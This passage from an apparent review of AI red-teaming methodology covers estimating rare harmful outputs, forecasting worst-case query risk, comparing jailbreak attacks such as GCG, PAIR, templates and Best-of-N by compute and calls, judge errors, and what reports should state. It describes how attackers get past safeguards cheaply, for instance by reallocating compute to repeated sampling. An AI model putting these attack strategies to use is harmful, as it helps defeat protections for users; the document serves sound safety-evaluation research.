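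Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. The method pauses several times while the model writes its answers. At each pause, it duplicates the partial answers in the less common groups, drops some from the more common ones, and adjusts the weights to compensate. Its errors on the three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. On the toxic stories, the best version was about twice as efficient as random sampling.

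Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. They lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 0.004% to 0.029%. Angell and colleagues' method, reusing the old samples, gave an estimate 58% too low, because the copy had concentrated on the kinds of story that met the stricter definition. The versions of Liu and colleagues' method were off by 1% to 14%.

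Yang and colleagues estimated the probability of much rarer events by training the copy's weights. They tested the method mainly on a harmless event, the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the text. The model computes that token's probability at every position, even if it then picks another token, so ordinary samples give an accurate reference value even for very rare tokens. For probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the training of the copy. But in tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one in twenty estimates for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$ was off by a factor of about 16 or more. A harmful meaning has no such reference value, so nobody can yet check whether the method works as well for harmful answers that are this rare.

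Underestimating the chance of a failure can also matter more than overestimating it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the related problem of how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and returned zero. Another method tended to overestimate. It did worse than Parulekar and Liu's own method when errors in both directions counted equally, but could do better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, so a developer screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

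### The same request in other words

An accurate risk estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make the requests more effective. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording.

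Ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings were much riskier than the original requests. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 random answers to the original wording and 100 to its worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. Each was the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical user's wording would raise the risk less, or lower it.

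A developer therefore has to know how risk varies over the whole range of queries. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries with a risk of at most $\tau$. If $n$ new queries come independently from the same distribution, the probability that at least one has a risk above $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of queries have a risk of at most 0.1, then 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including a riskier one.

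Angell and colleagues tested this formula on the 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to predict the rest, and found the predictions reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. The test shows that the formula can predict risk for new wordings of requests already in the sample, which is easier than predicting it for new requests. The formula also can't predict a risk higher than the highest in the 30%, because $F(\tau)$ is already 1 above that value.

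### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

To predict risks higher than any in the sample, a tester has to make an assumption about how the highest risks grow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each query risk $p$ into a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

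which rises with the risk. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the high end:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds has $S(\psi)=1/n$, so their forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries is

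$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the forecast rises with $n$. In terms of risk, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the size of the exponent by the same number. Here is an invented case in which it halves each time:

| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected risk | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-1}$ |

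A tester who sampled 1,000 queries would find none that fails much more often than once in 10,000 tries, but could forecast that 100,000 queries would include one that fails once in 10 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with up to 100,000 model-written queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of all harmful answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the simpler method's was too low 72% of the time.

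Accuracy varied widely around the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that share covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger samples improved accuracy, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

They also forecast the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ queries once. If the queries have risks $p_1,\dots,p_n$, this is

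$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The aggregate risk can be high even if each individual risk is low. Forecasts from samples of 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use by sampling whole answers and checking them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest risk would exceed one half.

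The method did less well in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, and measured the probability that the answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

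Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight. If it bends so that the highest risks grow faster than expected, the forecast is too low. The second is that the sample includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of including none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100. A line fitted to the scores of common prompts can't predict these failures if the common prompts carry no information about the rare kind.

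They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast is accurate on training examples, with a safeguard against simply making the model riskier. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on new passwords. A gentler version reduced it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The method needs training examples of the rare queries, or something like them, so it offers little protection against a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

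### Queries that nobody draws at random

Every estimate of a failure rate assumes a distribution of inputs. In the driving simulator, the program that generates the tracks defines that distribution exactly. Nobody has such a program for the queries people will send to a chatbot next year. Suppose a model fails, on average, on one in 1,000 harmful requests and never on other queries. If one query in 10,000 is a harmful request, the model fails once in ten million queries. If the share of harmful requests rises tenfold, so does the failure rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

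Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries come in. Angell and colleagues leave a realistic distribution of everyday prompts to future work. Their experiments cover only single answers from fairly small models that do not reason before answering, while an agent may take hundreds of steps, each with its own chance of failure.

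Attackers are a harder problem because they don't draw queries at random. Uesato and colleagues note that the quickest way to make an agent fail is to keep reusing the riskiest starting condition. Suppose one in a million prompts to a language model has a 50% chance of causing a failure and the others have none. People who pick prompts at random will see, on average, one failure in two million queries. An attacker who has found the risky prompt needs two attempts on average, and so does anyone the attacker shares it with. The average failure rate is the right figure for ordinary use, but the highest query risk that anyone can find matters more when the user is a determined attacker.

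## Can results be compared when attacks and their costs differ?

Finding a risky prompt may take an attacker one question or days of computing, so two attacks with the same success rate can pose very different threats. Most tests of language models limit only the number of attempts, which treats all attempts as equal even when some take much more computing than others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. They take the idea from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the effort needed to break it.

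### From attempts to operations

A language model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens, and working backwards through the model to get a gradient takes about twice as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this to three attacks. A template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made forms. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. The third attack is GCG, the gradient-based search, which here tests 128 variants of the prompt at every step. One attempt costs

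$$c_{\text{template}}=2N_ML_{\text{answer}}+2N_JL_J$$

$$c_{\text{rewrite}}=c_{\text{template}}+2N_AL_A$$

$$c_{\text{gradient}}=(128+3)\cdot 2N_ML_{\text{prompt}}+c_{\text{template}}$$

where $M$ is the model under attack, $J$ the judge and $A$ the model that rewrites prompts. The 3 covers the gradient. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, the search part of one GCG step takes about 183 trillion operations (183 TFLOPs). Writing an answer of 250 tokens takes 3.5 TFLOPs, so one step of the search costs as much as about 50 answers.

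A risk–compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, $R$, against the average number of operations spent per request, $\bar C$. Both rise with the number of attempts allowed, $\lambda$. The main summary figure is the average cost at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda):\ R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}$$

In an invented example, a template attack uses 5 TFLOPs per attempt and a gradient attack uses 100. Each attack stops making attempts on a request after its first success.

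| Attempts allowed | Template: success | Template: average cost | Gradient: success | Gradient: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 44% | 8.5 | 65% | 150 |
| 3 | 54% | 11.3 | 75% | 185 |

With up to two attempts per request, the template attack uses an average of 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 TFLOPs, because only 70% of requests need a second. The gradient attack succeeds more often in every row, so it would rank first in a test that counted attempts. But $C_{@0.5}$ is 11.3 TFLOPs for the template attack and 100 for the gradient attack, so an attacker with limited computing power would choose the templates.

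*TRACE* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, the average compute per request divided by the success rate, which gives the compute needed for each success. For the template attack, this is 16.7 TFLOPs if the attacker gives up after one attempt and 20.9 after three, so a tester has to state the stopping point. Dividing the figure for a defended model by the figure for the undefended one shows how much the defence increases the compute an attacker needs.

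### Does it cost more to break a larger or safer model?

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the three attacks on small open models, with at most ten attempts per request. Between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, $C_{@0.5}$ rose about 20-fold for the gradient attack (from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs) but only 2.8-fold for templates (from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs). They conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute, but poorly against those that need little.

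The success rates support part of this conclusion. With ten attempts, the gradient attack's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%. The cost figures are weaker evidence because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the gradient search takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. That probably explains most of the 20-fold rise in cost.

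The 2.8-fold rise for templates is low partly because the total includes the judge's compute. Ten answers from the smallest model would take at most about 3 TFLOPs, so most of the 8.2 TFLOPs must come from the judge, which uses about the same amount whichever model it judges. The absolute values are also uncertain, because Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's typical input as about 2,000 tokens, which would take about 32 TFLOPs per answer, more than several of their published totals.

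Beyer and colleagues divide the number of operations by the number of parameters so that model size doesn't distort comparisons between models. This figure is better for judging whether a model resists attacks, though the undivided figure better reflects how much computation an attacker who runs the model would need.

Safety training changed the results in opposite directions for different attacks. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety.

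| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | $C_{@0.5}$, original | $C_{@0.5}$, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written rewrites | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

A tester who used only rewrites would conclude that the training had worked, but one who used only gradient search would think it had backfired. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used natural-language prompts, while gradient search finds odd strings of tokens unlike natural language. This could explain why the training gave no protection against gradient search, but not why the attack succeeded nearly twice as often.

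Even for rewrites, which model is more robust depends on the attacker's budget. The original model was slightly more robust at small budgets, and the safety-trained model was more robust beyond a certain point. There are also differences between kinds of harm that the average doesn't show. On the safety-trained model, the template attack's $C_{@0.5}$ was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime.

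Further training can make a model easier to break. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is available in versions from each stage of its training. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after the final stage of reinforcement learning, which produces the version developers normally release.

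Ten attempts is a very low limit for gradient search, which *The Attacker Moves Second* describes as normally running for 500 steps, so "Not reached" in the table means only that ten steps were too few. The judge is another weakness. In one published example, the rewriting model gradually turned a request about hiding illegal downloads into a question about sharing open-source software. The attacked model gave ordinary advice, and the judge counted this as a successful attack. If this happened often, the success rates for rewrites are too high.

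### Improve the prompt or ask again?

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can use it to improve a prompt or to sample more answers to the current one. Most gradient attacks use nearly all of it on the prompt and then check a single answer. In the usual form of GCG, generating that answer takes less than 0.01% of the operations. Beyer and colleagues measured how many 256-token answers an attacker could sample with the computation needed for one step of improving the prompt.

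| Attack | Answers for the price of one step |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| GCG with the expected-score objective | 392 |

An attacker can therefore sample 184 more answers by running GCG for two fewer steps. If the prompt has a query risk of 2%, a single answer has only a 2% chance of being harmful, but 185 answers give the attacker about a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

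To find the best split of compute between improving the prompt and sampling answers, Beyer and colleagues ran the five attacks on four open models, saved the prompt from every step and sampled answers to each. Shifting compute towards sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total compute. It also matched the usual results with up to 100 times fewer operations. Matching them took the fewest operations when the attack stopped improving the prompt early and drew 100 to 200 answers. Whether the attack drew the answers at the end or spread them over the steps made little difference.

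Repeated sampling can't entirely replace searching for a better prompt. When Beyer and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the unaltered requests, 50 answers per request produced a success rate of 46%, and 1,000 answers raised it only to 65%. Prompts improved by GCG reached 84% with 50 answers. But of the five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. Much of the others' success seems to come from repeated tries or a good starting prompt.

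The number of answers also changed which model looked safer. With one answer per request, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Gemma usually refuses but occasionally gives a very harmful answer, which a test with one answer tends to miss. Some of the rise could be false alarms, although Beyer and colleagues chose a judge designed to raise few. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters.

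### Counting calls and dollars

Outsiders can't count a closed model's computing operations because its size is secret. An attacker who reaches the model through an online service isn't charged by the operation, and may lose the account after sending too many suspicious messages. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts calls to the attacked model and records calls to the attacker's own model separately.

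On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the prompts, with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt and tries again. With five calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls, 85.0% to 54.5%. Anyone who claims that one of these attacks is stronger therefore has to specify both the call limit and the model.

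Counting calls to the attacked model leaves out the attacker's other work. The best attack in the comparison, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% of requests after an average of 3.9 calls to that model. It needed so few because it called its own model many times to prepare each prompt. This suits an attacker who fears losing an account, but one with little computing power might prefer a different attack. Query limits are simpler for classifier attacks, since nearly all the work is passes through the attacked model.

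Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, express attack costs in dollars. In July 2026, they tested leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and looked for reusable attacks, meaning those that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only lower bounds for those two. Costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

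These prices depend on the attacker's skill. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were reusable, compared with 77% of the 500 that an experienced tester put together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An expert would therefore need far fewer tries, though the prices don't include the time it takes to become an expert. The models ranked in the same order with both sets of combinations.

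Timm and colleagues report that, when checked against human labels, their judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers overall and 33% in biology. If those rates held in the main test, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67% and would not count as reusable. The reported number of reusable attacks is therefore probably too low, and the reported prices too high. The test also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often the strongest against well-defended models.

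### One name for different quantities

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the estimates must be accurate. The paper explains the first condition by analogy with medical trials, where nobody would judge a treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in another.

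They give an example from work by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG on a version of Llama 2. Huang's method drew 392 answers to each request under various sampling settings and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. Over 392 answers, even a 1% chance per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The two rates therefore can't show which method is better.

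Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They drew 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unaltered requests, using highly random sampling, and got a success rate of 83%. In an earlier comparison of 17 attacks that also allowed about 50 tries, the best attack scored 88% on this model and most scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack that needs many tries should at least beat repetition.

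The second condition can fail even when two tests follow the same procedure. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers to half the requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones. On the second, it flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones. The measured success rates are then 60% and 46%, although the systems are equally safe. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it is the same for both systems.

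Real judges can reverse a ranking too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack with success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a judge based on ChatGPT.

The requests used in a test can be a poor sample of what it is meant to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a set is little evidence that a model is unsafe. Papers also apply different criteria for harm, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how these differences affect the results.

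Small samples add random error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that small samples give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. With 100 requests and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ten percentage points either way. More requests would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't correct a judge's bias or make a result based on one answer comparable with a result based on 392.

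### Simple tests or realistic ones?

Researchers disagree about whether tests of language models can measure progress. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and evaluate. Their best evidence is the history of image classifiers, where robustness is still largely unsolved after a decade, even though the tests had an exact goal, perturbation budget and score. For language models, "harmful" has no formal definition, no budget limits the prompt, and companies update closed models without notice. Researchers may not even be able to tell whether they are solving this vaguer problem.

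One reply is that the precise problem was artificial, and that the field looks less successful because it has turned to real threats. Another is that language models make one part of the task easier. A classifier has to keep recognising cats while resisting attacks, but a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues answer that people can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

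The results of Timm and colleagues count against the strongest form of this pessimism. They tested every model with the same pool of attacks and found large gaps between the leading models. Some defences therefore make a measurable difference against known attacks. The test left out adaptive attacks, so it can't show whether the worst case has improved.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers break the problem into parts they can measure. A test might cover only slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Another might use an open model trained to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Checking whether the key appears needs no judge, and the tester knows that a working prompt exists.

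The hidden key would restore a check that is missing from tests of language models. An image attack with a budget of 255/255 must succeed, so a failure shows that the search is broken. An unlimited search over prompts often fails on language models, and the tester can't tell whether the model is robust or the search is weak. The hidden key is a trigger that certainly exists, so failing to find it would show that the search is at fault.

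The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss themselves, is that doing well on a simple test may not make a system more robust in practice. Real systems have filters and monitoring for suspicious accounts, and people have found simple rewordings that automated attacks missed. In image research, training against larger L∞ changes made networks less robust to snow and warping. One objective that Schwinn and colleagues suggest, the probability of an agreeing answer, made the circuit-breaker defence look far stronger than it was.

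Schwinn and colleagues reply that they want simple tests alongside realistic ones, mainly to compare search methods. Their case is strong for that purpose, because a method that finds hidden triggers faster is a better search method, at least for that kind of trigger. But the test can't establish that a model is safe, since a model that doesn't reveal its key may still comply with a harmful request.

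Others think that a test has to adapt to each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested. For most of the 12, the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. The paper's tests ignore cost on the grounds that a defence is meant to stop attackers who know how it works, and that one which can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not provide real security.

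Because the attacks were adapted to each defence, the results can't rank the defences. Most defences were also tested on the benchmark from their original papers, and the paper reporting these results warns that its numbers are not necessarily comparable. Some of the evidence came from a contest with more than 500 human attackers, which would be hard to repeat for every new model. Ignoring the cost of attacks also leaves out information that a defender may want, since Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive can deter attackers as effectively as making them fail.

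The right test depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a defence is secure, one successful adaptive attack refutes the claim, however many resources the attack took. A buyer choosing between two imperfect systems needs both to be tested with the same attacks, judge and limits. For image classifiers, RobustBench publishes a standard score beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and a leaderboard for language models could do the same. It would probably attract fewer outside attacks, though, because re-testing a large language model takes much more time and money, as Schwinn and colleagues point out.

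### What a report has to state

To compare two results, a reader needs to know six things about each test. The last column gives a case where changing one of them changed the result.

| Item | What to state | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether any failure counts or only a particular one, and which requests or images the test covers | A denoising network lost its advantage on ImageNet once any error counted |
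| Region | Which inputs or internal states the attack may search, and any limits | One CIFAR-10 model kept 66.7% accuracy under the usual L∞ budget and 7.8% under the usual L1 budget |
| Objective | What the search maximises, and how it differs from the failure criterion | Success against the circuit breaker rose from 2% to 23% |
| Judge | Which judge, with what instructions and threshold, and its error rates for each system and attack | Four judges gave success rates from 3% to 53% for the same answers |
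| Samples | How many requests, how many answers to each, with what settings, and how the tester combined them | Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer and less safe with 50 |
| Cost | Attempts, calls and operations, including failed attempts and the attacker's own models | Best-of-N overtook TAP between 5 and 100 calls |

A report on a closed model also needs the model's exact version, the date of the test and any known filters. Timm and colleagues give the week of each test and how much reasoning they allowed each model, since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to attack.

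A single success rate can't supply all this, even with a careful description. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the published records were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. If a tester records the outcome and cost of every attempt, other researchers can calculate the success rate for one answer or 50, draw the risk–compute curve, and apply a different stopping rule. If the tester also keeps the answers, a better judge can score them later.
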